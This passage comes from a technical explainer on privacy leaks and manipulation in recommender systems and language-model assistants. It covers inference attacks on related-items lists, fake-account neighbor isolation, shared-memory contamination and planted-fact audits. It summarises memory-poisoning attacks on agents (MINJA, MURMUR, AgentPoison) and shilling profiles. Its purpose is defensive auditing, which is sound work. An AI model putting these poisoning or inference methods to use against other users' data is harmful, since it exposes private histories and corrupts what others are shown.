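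On Amazon, the researchers couldn't check most inferences because purchases are private, so they could only wait to see whether a customer later reviewed the inferred item. In one case, a film entered the lists for five items on the same day, and one customer had already reviewed all five. The film's sales rank went from just under 50,000 to under 20,000 by the following day, and the customer reviewed it within a month. The sales rank was useful because a new link between two items doesn't show which of them the customer has just bought. Chen, Xie and Lakshmanan, in *Thwarting Passive Privacy Attacks in Collaborative Filtering*, credit the attack with over 90% accuracy on Amazon, but the experiment did not measure accuracy there.

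The Netflix test is the only one with complete records to check against. Calandrino and colleagues sampled 10,000 of the 460,000 people in a public set of film ratings, because with all of them, most pairs of films would have received dozens of simultaneous ratings every day. They built an item-to-item recommender and attacked everyone in the sample for whom the attacker knew at least 100 ratings. Those people made about 1,510 new ratings in the month, so 4.5% is 68 ratings, or roughly one for every 23 people. The simulated site published exact scores and each person's number of ratings, which helped the attacker, but the researchers left out days on which a person rated more than five films, because guessing popular titles would have worked too well on those days.

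That effect of scale is a good reason not to apply these figures directly to a very large shop. Arvind Narayanan, one of Calandrino's co-authors, wrote in a blog post that users of larger sites were much safer and that, outside Hunch, the attacks worked on only a small proportion of users. But a large shop still has many items with few buyers, and the attacks' average accuracy there is a poor measure of the risk to those buyers.

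### Inference or a good guess?

An obvious objection is that the attacker may simply be guessing what someone like Ben would buy. The comparison with a predictor on Hunch, mentioned earlier, tests this. Calandrino and colleagues gave the predictor the same published statistics and the same known answers as the attack. For each secret question, it picked the answer X that maximized

P(X | Y₁) × P(X | Y₂) × … × P(X | Yₙ)

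where Y₁ to Yₙ are the known answers. The predictor's 33.75% and the attack's 73.75% amount to 27 and 59 of the 80 secret answers.

The size of this gap is somewhat misleading. The researchers chose the simulated users' answers at random according to how common each answer was on the site, apparently one question at a time. Knowing some of a simulated user's answers would then not help a predictor guess the rest, whereas real people's answers are correlated, so a predictor would probably do better on real people. But the same design strengthens the main point. General patterns could not have helped the attack either, so its advantage must have come from the changes that each user's answers made to the statistics.

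The Netflix test supports this with real histories. For each person, the researchers ranked all the films by how strongly an ordinary recommender would have predicted them. The median film inferred by the attack ranked below the top 1,000. The attack also gives an approximate date for each rating, which cannot be inferred from general taste.

An operator can run a similar test before launch by replaying stored transactions in order, marking half of each person's history as known to the attacker, and running the attack on every update. The test should include a predictor with the same information as the attacker. To see which inferences depend on the target, the operator can delete the target's new transactions and replay the period. If the attacker still infers that Ben bought *Diabetes*, the evidence came from somebody else. The operator should break down results by item popularity, since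 a low average can hide a high rate among rare items.

### Isolating one neighbor with fake accounts

User-based filtering allows a more direct attack. If the system bases each customer's recommendations on the k most similar customers, an attacker can open k fake accounts and give each one the items they know the target has. Each fake account should then have the other k − 1 fakes and the target as its neighbors. The fakes have only those items, so anything new that the system recommends to them must come from the target.

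The bookshop uses two neighbors, so the attacker needs two fake accounts. Ben now owns *Atlas*, *Baking*, *Chess*, *Diabetes* and *Gardening*. The table shows how similar a fake account is to everyone else, depending on which of Ben's books it copies.

| Other account | Fake copies *Atlas*, *Baking*, *Chess* | Fake also copies *Gardening* |
|---|---|---|
| Second fake | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ana | 1.00 | 0.87 |
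| Ben | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Chloe | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Dev | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Eva | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The attack fails with three books because Ana owns exactly those three, so she takes Ben's place as a neighbor and the shop has nothing new to recommend. If the attacker adds *Gardening*, each fake account's neighbors are Ben and the other fake account, and the shop recommends *Diabetes* to both fake accounts. The attacker can keep the accounts open to watch for Ben's later purchases. *Differentially Private User-based Collaborative Filtering Recommendation Based on K-means Clustering* (2018) describes this version, in which a fake account copies someone's old ratings to find out what that person has just rated.

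Calandrino and colleagues estimated that about eight known items would be enough in a dataset with hundreds of thousands of users, but they didn't test the attack. Frey, Guerraoui and colleagues tested it in *Collaborative Filtering Under a Sybil Attack* (2015), using 100,000 film ratings by 943 people. They used ten neighbors and ten fake accounts, and gave the attacker the target's scores as well as the titles. Even when the attacker knew half of the target's ratings, fewer than half of the guesses were right. When the attacker knew 30%, only about a quarter of the fake accounts had the target among their neighbors. Attacking many people at once made the attack less effective, because fake accounts aimed at one person became neighbors of those aimed at another.

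The attack failed for the same reason it failed with three books in the bookshop. All but 45 of the 943 people had a "perfectly similar" counterpart in the data. But this protection depends heavily on the software's similarity measure, which looked only at films that both people had rated. Under the formula that Frey and colleagues give, two people with a single film in common are always perfectly similar. The bookshop's formula divides by the size of each whole history, so such accidental matches would be much rarer and the attack might work better. Because the choice of measure can affect the result this way, an auditor has to test the one the system actually uses.

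The attack depends on several conditions:

- The attacker knows roughly how the system picks neighbors and how many it uses.
- The attacker can fill fake histories at an acceptable cost, which is easy with ratings but expensive with purchases.
- The known items single out the target.
- The system recommends neighbors' items directly, without mixing in much else.

Large modern recommenders usually don't meet the last condition. Item-to-item filtering and matrix factorization don't keep a short list of neighbors for each user, and later ranking stages mix in many other signals. But some language-model systems again use small neighborhoods, retrieving text from a few similar users, and there isolating one neighbor could expose text that person wrote.

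### Attacks on newer systems

Many recommenders now represent items with embeddings that a language model makes from their descriptions. Companies often share these embeddings with contractors, partly because they believe nobody can read them. Beková and Alves (2026), in *Encoded but Exposed*, tested this belief by embedding public text with the same language model and looking for the closest match to each shared embedding. They measured success by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the right item. It is 1 if the right item always comes first, and about 0.002 for random guesses among 5,000 items.

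With 5,000 films and one common text encoder, the attack scored 0.86 when the attacker had only film titles and the company had embedded only plot descriptions. It scored 0.71 when the attacker used AI-written descriptions, so the attacker didn't need a copy of the company's text. Having a language model rewrite the company's descriptions without names or titles lowered these scores to 0.08 and 0.33, but also made the film recommender less accurate.

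An anonymous table of ratings becomes more dangerous once the contractor can name the items. Someone who knows a few of Ben's ratings can look for the row that contains them and read the rest. Beková and Alves found that identification improved the more ratings the attacker knew. The attack requires access to the table, so an ordinary customer of the shop could not carry it out.

Other attacks start from the recommendations shown to the target. Xin, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the User Behavior Leakage from Recommender System Exposure*, trained neural networks to infer a person's past clicks from their current recommendations, without knowing the recommendation algorithm. They point out that companies guard click histories but may pass logs of recommendations between departments. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) infers personal attributes from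 recommendation lists, even when the attacker knows none of the person's interactions. For recommenders built on language models, *Privacy Risks of LLM-Empowered Recommender Systems* (2025) reconstructs the prompt, including the preference history in it, from the model's output.

These attacks concern a different leak from the one in the related-items lists. Ben's recommendations reflect his own history, so they could expose it even if the shop had no other customers. The attacks matter for leakage between users when other people can see his list, for example on a shared family account or a public profile.

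Personal agents can also leak information about their users. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, study what an outsider can learn from ordinary interactions with someone's agent. If the agent picks a vegetarian restaurant without being asked to, and later picks vegetarian catering, the outsider can infer its user's diet. The paper's attack, UMPeek, needs no prior knowledge of the user and adapts each request to the agent's previous answers. It scored more than six times as high as the best earlier method. Filtering the agent's responses still left substantial leakage.

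The idea closest to the original attack comes from language modeling. *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Rühle and colleagues, 2019) shows that comparing a model before and after an update can reveal detailed information about changes in its training data. An operator who retrains a shared model on new users' text and leaves the old version available gives an attacker both versions to compare.

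### When contact suggestions reveal a private link

In the best-known real case, a psychiatrist learned in the summer of 2015 that Facebook's People You May Know feature was suggesting her patients to one another. According to Sophos News (2016), which retold her interview with the journalist Kashmir Hill, some of the patients had HIV and others had attempted suicide. A patient could guess how a suggested stranger might be connected to them with only one piece of auxiliary information, the identity of their own psychiatrist.

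The cause was never established. Fortune (2016) thought the obvious explanation was that Facebook had matched people through the psychiatrist's phone number, but a spokesperson would neither confirm nor deny it. If that explanation is right, one patient's contact list changed what another patient saw.

*Facebook and Discovering Your Sensitive Contacts in Two Easy Steps* (Weaver, 2016) explained how someone could exploit such matching deliberately. A reporter with a list of politicians' private numbers could open a separate fake account for each politician and upload only that person's number as a contact. Since the account has no other connections, anyone Facebook suggests to it probably has a link to the politician, perhaps as a doctor or a confidential source. This method, which Weaver did not report carrying out, is the nearest-neighbor attack applied to contacts, and it needs only one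 known item per target.

### Reducing what the outputs reveal

**Hiding exact scores** removes the most useful signal. Hunch's covariances showed every small increase, but a ranked list shows a purchase only if it changes the order. Shorter lists also help, because one purchase is more likely to change the order near the bottom than at the top. The LibraryThing results show that an attacker who sees only rankings can still succeed.

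**Batched updates** combine more people's actions in each change. Last.fm, a music service, made only one update during its six-month test, covering about four months of listening, and the attack was much less accurate. The service also changed its algorithm at the same time, which may also have reduced the accuracy. Calandrino and colleagues suggest updating rare items only a few times a year, though this would miss a sudden rise in popularity. If Ben is the only person to buy *Diabetes* all spring, a quarterly update hides the date but can still reveal the purchase. It would be safer to release a change only after enough different customers have contributed to it.

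**Minimum counts** keep an item off public lists until enough people have bought it. Last.fm tended not to publish lists for unpopular tracks, where a single listener has the most effect. The rule should also apply to pairs of items, since two popular books may have only one buyer in common. An attacker can still defeat it with fake accounts. If a shop shows a pair once ten people have bought both items, the attacker can buy both from nine accounts and wait for the target to become the tenth buyer.

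Dropping rare items also loses information, and grouping them may preserve more. Xu, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *What Unlinked Aggregates Still Prove*, studied a merchant who publishes purchase counts so that outsiders can compare recommenders. Exact counts for separate groups of users settled more comparisons but revealed more about individual purchases. Noisy counts for each item were too imprecise to settle any comparison between two personalized recommenders, but noisy counts settled one such comparison after the researchers combined less popular items into bins.

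If the shop adds fresh noise each time someone loads a page, an attacker can reload it many times and average the noise away. Chen and colleagues tested adding noise to the underlying ratings, using two sets of film ratings. The noise spoiled the lists, and in the worst case an attacker could still be certain about someone.

Chen and colleagues propose editing the lists instead. Let B be a set of known items, t a candidate item and δ the highest acceptable chance of a correct inference. The site checks whether

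(people who have everything in B and also t) / (people who have everything in B) ≤ δ

In the bookshop, two people own *Atlas*, *Baking* and *Chess*, and one of them owns *Diabetes*, so the fraction is 1/2. With δ at 0.1, the shop can't let *Diabetes* newly appear in all three lists, so it replaces the book in at least one of them. If an item was already on the list and moved up, the site can put it back where it was, which is a smaller change than replacing it. In the tests, most lists did not change.

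The method protects only against comparisons of public lists, within a window of updates that the site must choose. It also assumes that everyone who has the known items is equally likely to have the candidate, so an attacker with another clue about Ben can do better than the method assumes. Formal guarantees based on differential privacy limit one person's influence no matter what the attacker knows, but Calandrino and colleagues knew of none in 2011 that could handle frequently updated lists for every item.

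**Limits on automated access** slow large-scale collection. Hunch allowed 5,000 requests a day per developer key, but the attack needed only 500 to 2,500 a day per target, and an attacker could get more keys.

**Opt-outs** often don't prevent this attack. Amazon let customers exclude a purchase from their own recommendations, mainly so that gifts wouldn't distort them. To protect Ben, the shop would have to exclude *Diabetes* from the calculations behind everyone else's recommendations and the public lists.

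## Checking language-model assistants that share users' text, memory or adapters

A language-model assistant with Ben's notes in its prompt can repeat them to Ana. With a related-items list, by contrast, an attacker can see only that somebody's purchase changed the list, and has to work out whose. What can leak, and how, depends on whether the assistant retrieves similar users' documents, uses adapter parts shared between users, or is an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a database) with one memory for all users.

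### Testing with planted facts

The same basic test works for all three designs. The auditor invents a detail that nobody could guess, such as "Ben goes to the Larkmoor clinic on Thursdays", and adds it to one test user's data. The auditor then sends the same requests from other accounts, once with the detail in the system and once without it, and looks for it in four places:

1. whatever the system stores or learns for general use
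2. the text it retrieves for another user
3. the final prompt that the model receives
4. the answer

The run without the detail shows how often a match turns up by chance. Checking all four places shows which safeguard failed. If the detail about the clinic reaches Ana's prompt but not her answer, Ben is protected only because the model didn't repeat it, and a differently worded question might bring it out. The auditor should look for paraphrases as well as exact words. The auditor should also plant many different details, since finding nothing in 300 independent attempts is still compatible with a leak rate of 1%.

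To test for influence instead of exposure, the auditor can plant a harmless rule, such as "sign every letter *Yours in haste*", and see whether other people's letters end that way.

### Documents from similar users

*Retrieval Augmented Generation with Collaborative Filtering for Personalized Text Generation* describes a system called CFRAG. It takes five documents from each of the users most similar to Ana, ranks them by how well they fit her request and her apparent preferences, and puts the best five into the prompt. The main tests of *ClusterRAG* used only one similar user and two documents.

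Both papers report results on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized tasks, and both include a version of the system that uses only the person's own history. The difference in scores between that version and the full system is the performance an operator would lose by keeping users' data separate.

| System and task | No history | Own history only | With similar users |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFRAG, choosing a citation (accuracy) | 0.499 | 0.640 | 0.653 |
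| CFRAG, tagging films (accuracy) | 0.299 | 0.494 | 0.534 |
| CFRAG, predicting ratings (mean error in stars) | 0.502 | 0.344 | 0.281 |
| ClusterRAG, choosing a citation (accuracy) | 0.630 | 0.645 | 0.690 |
| ClusterRAG, tagging films (accuracy) | 0.520 | 0.649 | 0.661 |
| ClusterRAG, predicting ratings (mean error in stars) | 0.371 | 0.271 | 0.270 |

In most rows, a person's own history accounts for most of the improvement. For film tags in CFRAG, it accounts for about five-sixths. The exception is ClusterRAG's citation task, where documents from the similar user alone scored 0.674, better than the person's own. The tasks where pooling helps also differ between the two systems. Similar users' data cut CFRAG's rating error by 18% but made no real difference to ClusterRAG's. The results come from different language models, and the ClusterRAG figures come from single runs, so an operator can't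 tell from this table how much performance would be lost by keeping users' data separate and has to measure it on the intended task.

*CoPersona* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shares less of the original text. A language model summarizes each person's reviews under headings such as tone or genre preference and may attach up to two short quotes. For each heading, the system finds up to five similar users and adds their summaries and quotes to the prompt. A separate branch combines numerical versions of the summaries and passes the result to the model as a soft prompt, made of learned numbers instead of words.

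On book reviews, the full system had a ROUGE-1 score of 0.395, which measures word overlap with the review the person really wrote. The score was 0.382 without the neighbors' text and 0.367 without the numerical branch. Zhang and colleagues did not remove both at once, so these figures don't show how much the score would drop if each user's data were kept separate. They also tried using the person's own most recent reviews instead of those that matched the request's keywords. This raised the score by 0.011, almost as much as the neighbors' text had added. An operator who wants better results should probably try this sort of change before showing one customer's words to a model that is answering another customer.

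The text itself, including its facts, can cross between users in these designs. The CFRAG paper illustrates this with a news headline. The user's own history lets the model work out that "she" is Hillary Clinton, and articles from similar users let it work out that "his" refers to Donald Trump. This is harmless with public figures, but the model would use a private fact in the same way.

The risk is higher when a system consults fewer similar users. If it consults only one, the nearest-neighbor attack might need only one fake account, though the attacker would have to know enough of Ben's writing to imitate it.

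None of the three papers reports a test of leakage or of hostile users. CFRAG's designers avoided fine-tuning partly because the model might retain user information, yet their system gives the model other people's documents at every request. *ClusterRAG* acknowledges in its ethics statement that mishandled data could leak, and recommends anonymizing it and controlling access. But removing Ben's name from a document does little to protect him if the document describes his illness and the reader knows he wrote it.

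An auditor testing this design should plant facts in Ben's documents and create test users who resemble him to varying degrees. If the test users have nothing in common with Ben, the system will never retrieve his documents, and the auditor will find no leak even if there are no safeguards. The membership attacks on examples in a recommender's prompt are also worth adapting, because this prompt also contains other people's records.

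### Shared adapter parts

LINEUP, the adapter system by Sui and colleagues, does not put other users' documents into the prompt. It has a shared bank of 32 adapter pieces. The system selects candidates based on a person's history, uses the current request to determine how to combine four of them, and makes a final correction using the person's eight-number code.

Compared with a private adapter for each user, LINEUP raised accuracy on film tags from 0.619 to 0.645 and cut the mean error on product ratings from 0.181 to 0.152 stars. With only one record of a person's history, it categorized news with an accuracy of 0.806, compared with 0.793 for the private adapter. Sui and colleagues estimate that LINEUP needs 151 MB of storage in total for 1,024 users, while private adapters need 8.6 GB.

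These figures understate how much performance full isolation would lose, because the private adapters were added to a model already adapted to the task, which normally means training on pooled data. That adaptation raised accuracy on film tags from 0.032 to 0.470, though much of the gain probably came from learning to answer in the right format. An operator who calls a system isolated because each customer has a private adapter should therefore say whose data trained the underlying model.

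The bank could leak facts between users if training made it memorize something from one person's history. To test this, the auditor can plant a different invented detail in each of many histories and include a random half of the details in training. The auditor then asks the trained system about every detail from other accounts and compares the probabilities it gives to the included details with those it gives to the rest. Each request uses only four of the bank's 32 pieces, so the test accounts need histories that activate the same pieces as the history containing the detail. Otherwise, the test might not use the weights that hold it.

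The main LINEUP experiments include no privacy test, and the ethics statement says that the shared components still need safeguards. Membership attacks on ordinary adapters have shown that such weights can reveal their training data. A person's code is a much smaller risk because it is only 16 bytes and the operator can delete it. But deleting the code does not change the bank, which may have been trained on that person's history.

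### What a common memory adds

An agent with a memory shared between users can learn from one person's mistake and help the next person avoid it. *Who Remembers What?* (Wang, Unal and colleagues, 2026) measured this benefit by having five synthetic users work with seven agents on programming, spreadsheet and similar tasks over three rounds. It compared several kinds of memory, including the paper's own system, MIXUA, which sets who may read each lesson separately.

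| Who can read a saved lesson | Gain in tasks passed over no memory | Gain on tasks tried before only by other users with other agents |
|---|---|---|
| One user with one agent | 4.3 points | 1.6 points |
| One user with any agent | 8.8 points | 3.3 points |
| Everybody | 11.5 points | 8.9 points |
| MIXUA, depending on the lesson | 12.8 to 16.3 points | 10.7 to 13.9 points |

The second row is the right baseline for isolation between users, because agents can share one person's memory without exposing it to anyone else. In that comparison, keeping users separate lowered scores by between 2.7 and 7.5 points. Using the narrower memory in the first row as the baseline would overstate the value of sharing.

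Most tasks in the later rounds were repeats, so a saved lesson could contain the solution to the task being attempted. Wang and colleagues ran a separate experiment with randomly assigned tasks and looked at those nobody had attempted before. MIXUA gained 10.1 points on these tasks and a store open to everybody gained 5.5, so at least some of the benefit comes from lessons that carry over to new tasks.

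### Contamination without an attacker

The same sharing can lead an assistant to apply one user's conventions to another user for whom they are wrong. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, call this unintentional cross-user contamination. In their opening example, one hospital user asks how many patients there were last year and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent saves this definition. A later user asks the same question, meaning the calendar year, and gets the wrong number with no sign of the error.

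They distinguish three types:

- Semantic contamination changes what a request means. One user wants microbiology cultures to count as lab tests on a particular dashboard, and the agent then counts them for someone who asks for the five most frequent lab tests.
- Transformation contamination changes how the agent processes data. One user wants costs rounded to the nearest whole number, and the agent rounds them for a user who needs exact figures.
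- Procedural contamination changes how the agent goes about a task. One user agrees that messages containing links are usually automated and can be skipped, and the agent leaves them out when someone else asks for a ranking by total messages.

To measure this, they ran each later request with and without the first user's interaction in the shared memory, and counted a contamination if the added record made the result worse.

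Yang and colleagues wrote 34 such conventions by hand, all reasonable in their original setting, and paired each with up to three related requests from later users. They kept only requests that the agent answered correctly without the convention in memory, and ran each pair three times. Two sets of tests used EHRAgent, which writes code to query hospital databases and keeps past questions and solutions as examples. These tests used two collections of intensive-care records, MIMIC-III and eICU. The remaining tests simulated a Slack workspace in which the agent sees everybody's past conversations. All the tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

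As a remedy, they then tried having a language model rewrite each interaction before storage. The model keeps the facts and the reusable steps, removes personal preferences and local rules, and saves nothing if it can't separate the two. The table gives contamination rates before and after this cleaning.

| Type | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 59% → 28% | 89% → 63% | 83% → 0% |
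| Transformation | 69% → 47% | 67% → 7% | 20% → 7% |
| Procedural | 44% → 41% | 64% → 50% | 67% → 7% |
| All | 60% → 41% | 71% → 33% | 57% → 6% |

The overall rates of 57–71% show how often a shared agent misapplies a risky record when it has the opportunity, because the researchers chose conventions that would cause errors if reused and requests likely to trigger them. The rates do not measure how often such opportunities arise in an office, so they do not mean that most requests to a shared agent go wrong. The samples are also small. The Slack percentages are consistent with 31 contaminated runs out of 54 before cleaning and 3 out of 54 after, and these runs came from only nine conventions.

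An operator repeating the test should add a control in which the new record is harmless and unrelated. The agent's answers vary from run to run, and a longer memory might affect them whatever the new record contains, so the convention may not have caused all of the changes.

The errors were often hard to notice. On eICU, 98% of the failures before cleaning were wrong answers rather than missing ones, and about 69% of all test runs ended in a plausible but false result. On MIMIC-III, 41% of the failures produced no answer, so the user could at least see that something had gone wrong. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to MIMIC-III's more complicated structure, in which altered code is more likely to crash.

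### Why stored code resists cleaning

On Slack, a convention exists only as text, so once the cleaner deletes the sentence, the agent has nothing left to follow. An EHRAgent record also contains the code that solved the original problem. The cleaner removes the sentence asking for rounded costs, but the rounding command stays in the code. When a similar question arrives, the agent retrieves the record, copies the code and rounds again, now without any explanation that could warn the user.

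How many errors survive cleaning depends partly on how heavily the agent relies on old code. Cleaning almost eliminated transformation errors on eICU but left them at 47% on MIMIC-III, although the conventions were similar. MIMIC-III queries use an average of 2.7 tables, and more than half need at least three table joins. Such queries are hard to write from scratch, so the agent copies more old code.

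A program that inspects code could in principle find and remove a rounding command or a date condition, because each is in one place. But a procedure may determine the order of the joins, the intermediate totals and the flow of the whole program, so there is no single line to delete. This would explain why procedural contamination on MIMIC-III fell only from 44% to 41%.

Yang and colleagues suggest two ideas but tested neither. The first is to store a cleaned description of the task and have the agent write new code from it each time. This gives up some of the benefit of keeping solutions, especially on difficult databases. The second is to label each record with its user, task and scope, and check that it still applies before using it for someone else.

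Ordinary text can also change when an agent saves it to memory. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which an agent's notes stated a claim with more confidence than the user had. Editing the notes made the agents rely on the claim less. An auditor should therefore compare the stored note with both the original conversation and the final answer.

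### Private facts in a shared memory

Besides giving users wrong results through contamination, a shared memory can give them correct information about someone else. The MIXUA experiments tested for this by planting facts about synthetic users. Each synthetic user had nine items of identifying information that were always private, plus other facts classed as private or not based on real people's answers to a privacy survey. The researchers left these facts in ordinary-looking files in the agents' working folders, such as a half-completed loan application called "form.txt", then looked for them in the parts of the memory that other users could read.

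MIXUA splits the record of each task into a reusable part and a protected part and gives them to separate writers. The writer that handles protected material can save only to the memory of the user who owns that material. When an agent later retrieves lessons for a user, it can search that user's memory and the shared ones, but never another user's. Three of the four versions had no private facts turn up in forbidden places in about 18,000 searches each. The fourth had four violations, or 0.02%, which disappeared when the system periodically reviewed the whole store.

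This is strong evidence that the design works under these conditions, which were fairly mild. The agents opened a planted file in only 11–26% of attempts, so many facts may never have had a chance to leak. A stricter measure would count only the facts that an agent had read. No one tried to extract the information or mislead the system, either. Wang and colleagues say that low leakage in their tests does not justify a shared memory without access control and a privacy review.

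Preferences about documents, such as file names, date formats and the order of sections, crossed between users more often, in 0.9–4.8% of searches. A likely reason is that "put the date at the end" looks like a useful lesson, while a loan application is obviously private. Disclosing these preferences is harmless, but they are the sort of local convention that causes contamination.

Whether a fact is private can also depend on who is asking and why. A manager may need to know that Ben is away on Thursdays without needing to know about the clinic. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built around such cases. Its labels record whether each piece of information is appropriate for the task and which users may have it. The benchmark tests for unintended leaks in answers, messages between agents and memory.

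The system's design affected the results of these tests, but the models' own mistakes limited how much it could help. Even state-of-the-art models did not reliably filter out inappropriate content or restrict it to authorized users. This fits with the MIXUA results, because a storage rule can keep protected material in the right place only if that material is first correctly identified.

### Deliberate poisoning through shared memory

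An attacker can exploit the same path on purpose. Two attacks from 2025 do this, and Yang and colleagues took the shared-memory and group-chat settings for their experiments from them. In MINJA, an attacker with no access to the memory database uses only ordinary queries to get the agent to save harmful records, which the agent later retrieves and acts on for another user. MURMUR concerns agents that work with a group and keep the whole conversation as context, so one member's messages can affect what the agent later does for the others.

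The attacker therefore has the same access as an ordinary user, who in a recommender can change only one row. One record in an agent's memory can do more damage than one row of purchases, because the agent may treat the record as an instruction or a proven method. The record can also stay inactive for weeks until a matching request arrives, and a filter that examines one conversation at a time will cover only half of the attack. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier attack, AgentPoison, in which the attacker could alter the agent's stored documents directly. It succeeded more than 80% of the time with less than 0.1% of the corpus poisoned.

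The contamination results suggest that defenders can't rely on spotting malicious language. A record with an instruction to skip messages with links reads the same whether its author was careless or hostile, and the agent followed such records even though nobody had designed them to spread.

### Comparing the defenses

One defense is to clean records before storing them. The others change where the system keeps data, what it retrieves, what reaches the model and what the operator can delete.

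| Defense | What it stops | What can still cross |
|---|---|---|
| A separate store for each user | Text and code moving between users through memory | Anything in shared weights or caches |
| An ownership filter on retrieval | Private records reaching people without permission | Records with the wrong label, and bad records that everyone may read |
| A check on the final prompt | Labeled text that the current user may not see, whatever its source | Unlabeled text, and anything in the weights |
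| Deletable per-user parts | Later effects of a part after its owner has left | Copies and lessons already in shared parts |

If each user has a separate store, a planted fact should never appear in another user's retrieved text, so even one appearance means a bug. The auditor should also test caches, because some systems save a model's internal state to avoid processing the same text again. Lin and colleagues report that this state can carry information from the context in which the model built it.

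Ownership filters keep more of the benefit of pooling, and MIXUA is the best evidence for them. It lets people read a lesson only if the lesson is valid for them and the system may disclose it to them. This rule is harder to apply when the system combines records. A summary of Ben's and Ana's notes should be open only to people who may read both, and if the system labels it with the name of whoever triggered it, the other person's information will be exposed. MIXUA also has no label for information that belongs to a team, so it must either restrict that information to one user or open it to everybody.

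Filters do little against poisoning, since an attacker wants a poisoned record to be in the shared memory. MIXUA stores where each lesson came from, which would help an operator trace and remove a bad one, but its designers did not test it against malicious contributors.

A check on the final prompt is the last chance to catch a mistake, because the prompt by then combines everything from retrieval, memory and tools. The simplest version labels each passage with its permitted readers and removes any passage the current user isn't permitted to read. This takes little compute and is predictable, but it relies on the labels being correct. A second language model could judge unlabeled text, though the results from Gupta and colleagues are a reason not to rely on such judgments alone. Neither the MIXUA experiments nor those on contamination tested a check at this point, so its benefit over a good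 retrieval filter is unknown.

Deletion is difficult once the agent has learned from a record. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent developed new skills from its earlier ones. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance, while removing everything derived from them recovered more, but not all of it. To delete Ben's data properly, an operator has to know which summaries, skills and adapters came from it.

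### What the Separable Expert Architecture measured

Operators can avoid this problem by never mixing users' data. *Separable Expert Architecture* (Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach, 2026) combines a fixed language model and four shared adapters (for security, code, data and general use) with a private folder for each user. The folder holds 2–5 MB of settings, including a small personal adapter. Training the personal adapter never changes the shared parts, and the operator forgets a user by deleting their folder.

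They report "contamination" scores of 0.009 and 0.049 for two language models and conclude that no cross-user leakage occurs. But the score measures how much more similar different users' outputs are than their shared model would explain, not whether information leaked. If the assistant told Ana the name of Ben's clinic in the middle of a long answer, the overlap between her outputs and his would hardly change. And two people who both like short, formal answers would have similar outputs even if neither learned anything about the other.

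The test users also made a low score easy to get. Schneider and colleagues used four synthetic profiles in four different fields, which they acknowledge is the easiest configuration for testing isolation, and they planted no private facts.

Their deletion test has a related weakness. It compares word frequencies in answers generated without the user's folder with those in saved answers from the shared model, which had no folder either. Between 82% and 89% of the comparisons passed. Because both sets of answers come from the same model, the failures probably reflect random variation, as the researchers say, and the passes show mainly that the software left the folder out. The pass rate also depends heavily on the chosen tolerance, falling to 17–24% when the tolerance is halved and rising to 97–99% when it is increased by half. A test based on word frequencies would also be unlikely to detect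 one rare fact.

The better argument for isolation comes from the design. One user's folder can't affect another user's answers if no user's data ever enters the shared parts and the software never loads the wrong folder. An auditor can check the first condition by tracing the training data. To check the second, the auditor can plant facts in the folders of two users with similar interests and send many requests from each account, including simultaneous ones. The folders also need protection from theft, because a thief could load one into a copy of the same open model and study its owner's habits.

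This isolation has the usual drawback that users gain nothing from one another's experience. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the shared adapters could later learn from users' interactions, with added noise to protect individuals. Deleting a user's folder would then no longer remove everything the system had learned from that user, and the protection would depend on the noise, which they have not tested.

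## Measuring how far fake accounts can change other users' recommendations

A collaborative recommender has to learn from everybody, including people who sign up only to mislead it, so it can't keep each user's data separate as an assistant can. In the bookshop example, one fake account was enough to put *Fishing* at the top of Chloe's list. To measure what such accounts could do to a real system, an operator adds simulated fake accounts to an offline copy of the data, retrains the recommender, and counts how many genuine users are now recommended the attacker's item.

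### Setting up the test

The operator has to specify the attacker's goal, knowledge and budget. *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) describes three goals: promoting an item, suppressing one, and making the whole system so unreliable that people stop using it, which a competitor might want. The attacker may know only a few public averages, or the algorithm and every rating. The budget covers the number of accounts, the number of items each one can rate or buy, and the effort of getting past barriers such as CAPTCHAs.

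The main measure is the hit ratio:

HR@K(t) = (genuine users without item t who see t in their top K) / (all genuine users without item t)

In the original bookshop table, Ana, Ben and Chloe don't own *Fishing*. It is the top recommendation for none of them before the attack and for Chloe afterwards, so HR@1 rises from 0 to 1/3. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2019) also counts only users who don't already have the target item. Other papers divide by all genuine users, which here would give 1/5. The poisoning ratio also depends on which accounts are counted, since one fake account is 20% of the five genuine users but 17% of all six accounts.

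The operator checks for suppression by looking for a fall in the hit ratio. To check for general damage, the operator hides some of each genuine user's choices before training and sees whether the system recommends those choices less often after the attack.

Many early studies measured how much fake accounts shifted predicted ratings. Lam and Riedl considered these shifts a poor guide to what users see, as did Eskandanian and colleagues.

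The operator also needs the hit ratio without an attack, measured over several training runs, because some items reach people's lists anyway. For recommenders built on language models, *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) reports hits for the target item even with no fake accounts, since the model also responds to the item's description. As a control, the operator can add the same fake accounts without the target item. If the hit ratio rises just as much, the extra data caused the change rather than the attacker's purchases of the target.

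### Random, average and bandwagon profiles

The simplest fake accounts give the target item the top rating and rate other items by a fixed rule. The attacker needs these other ratings, called filler, to make the account look like a genuine user's.

| Profile | Filler items | Filler ratings | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Chosen at random | Close to the average of all ratings | The overall average and spread |
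| Average | Chosen at random | Close to each item's own average | Every filler item's average |
| Bandwagon | Some very popular items, the rest random | Usually as in the random profile | Which items are popular |

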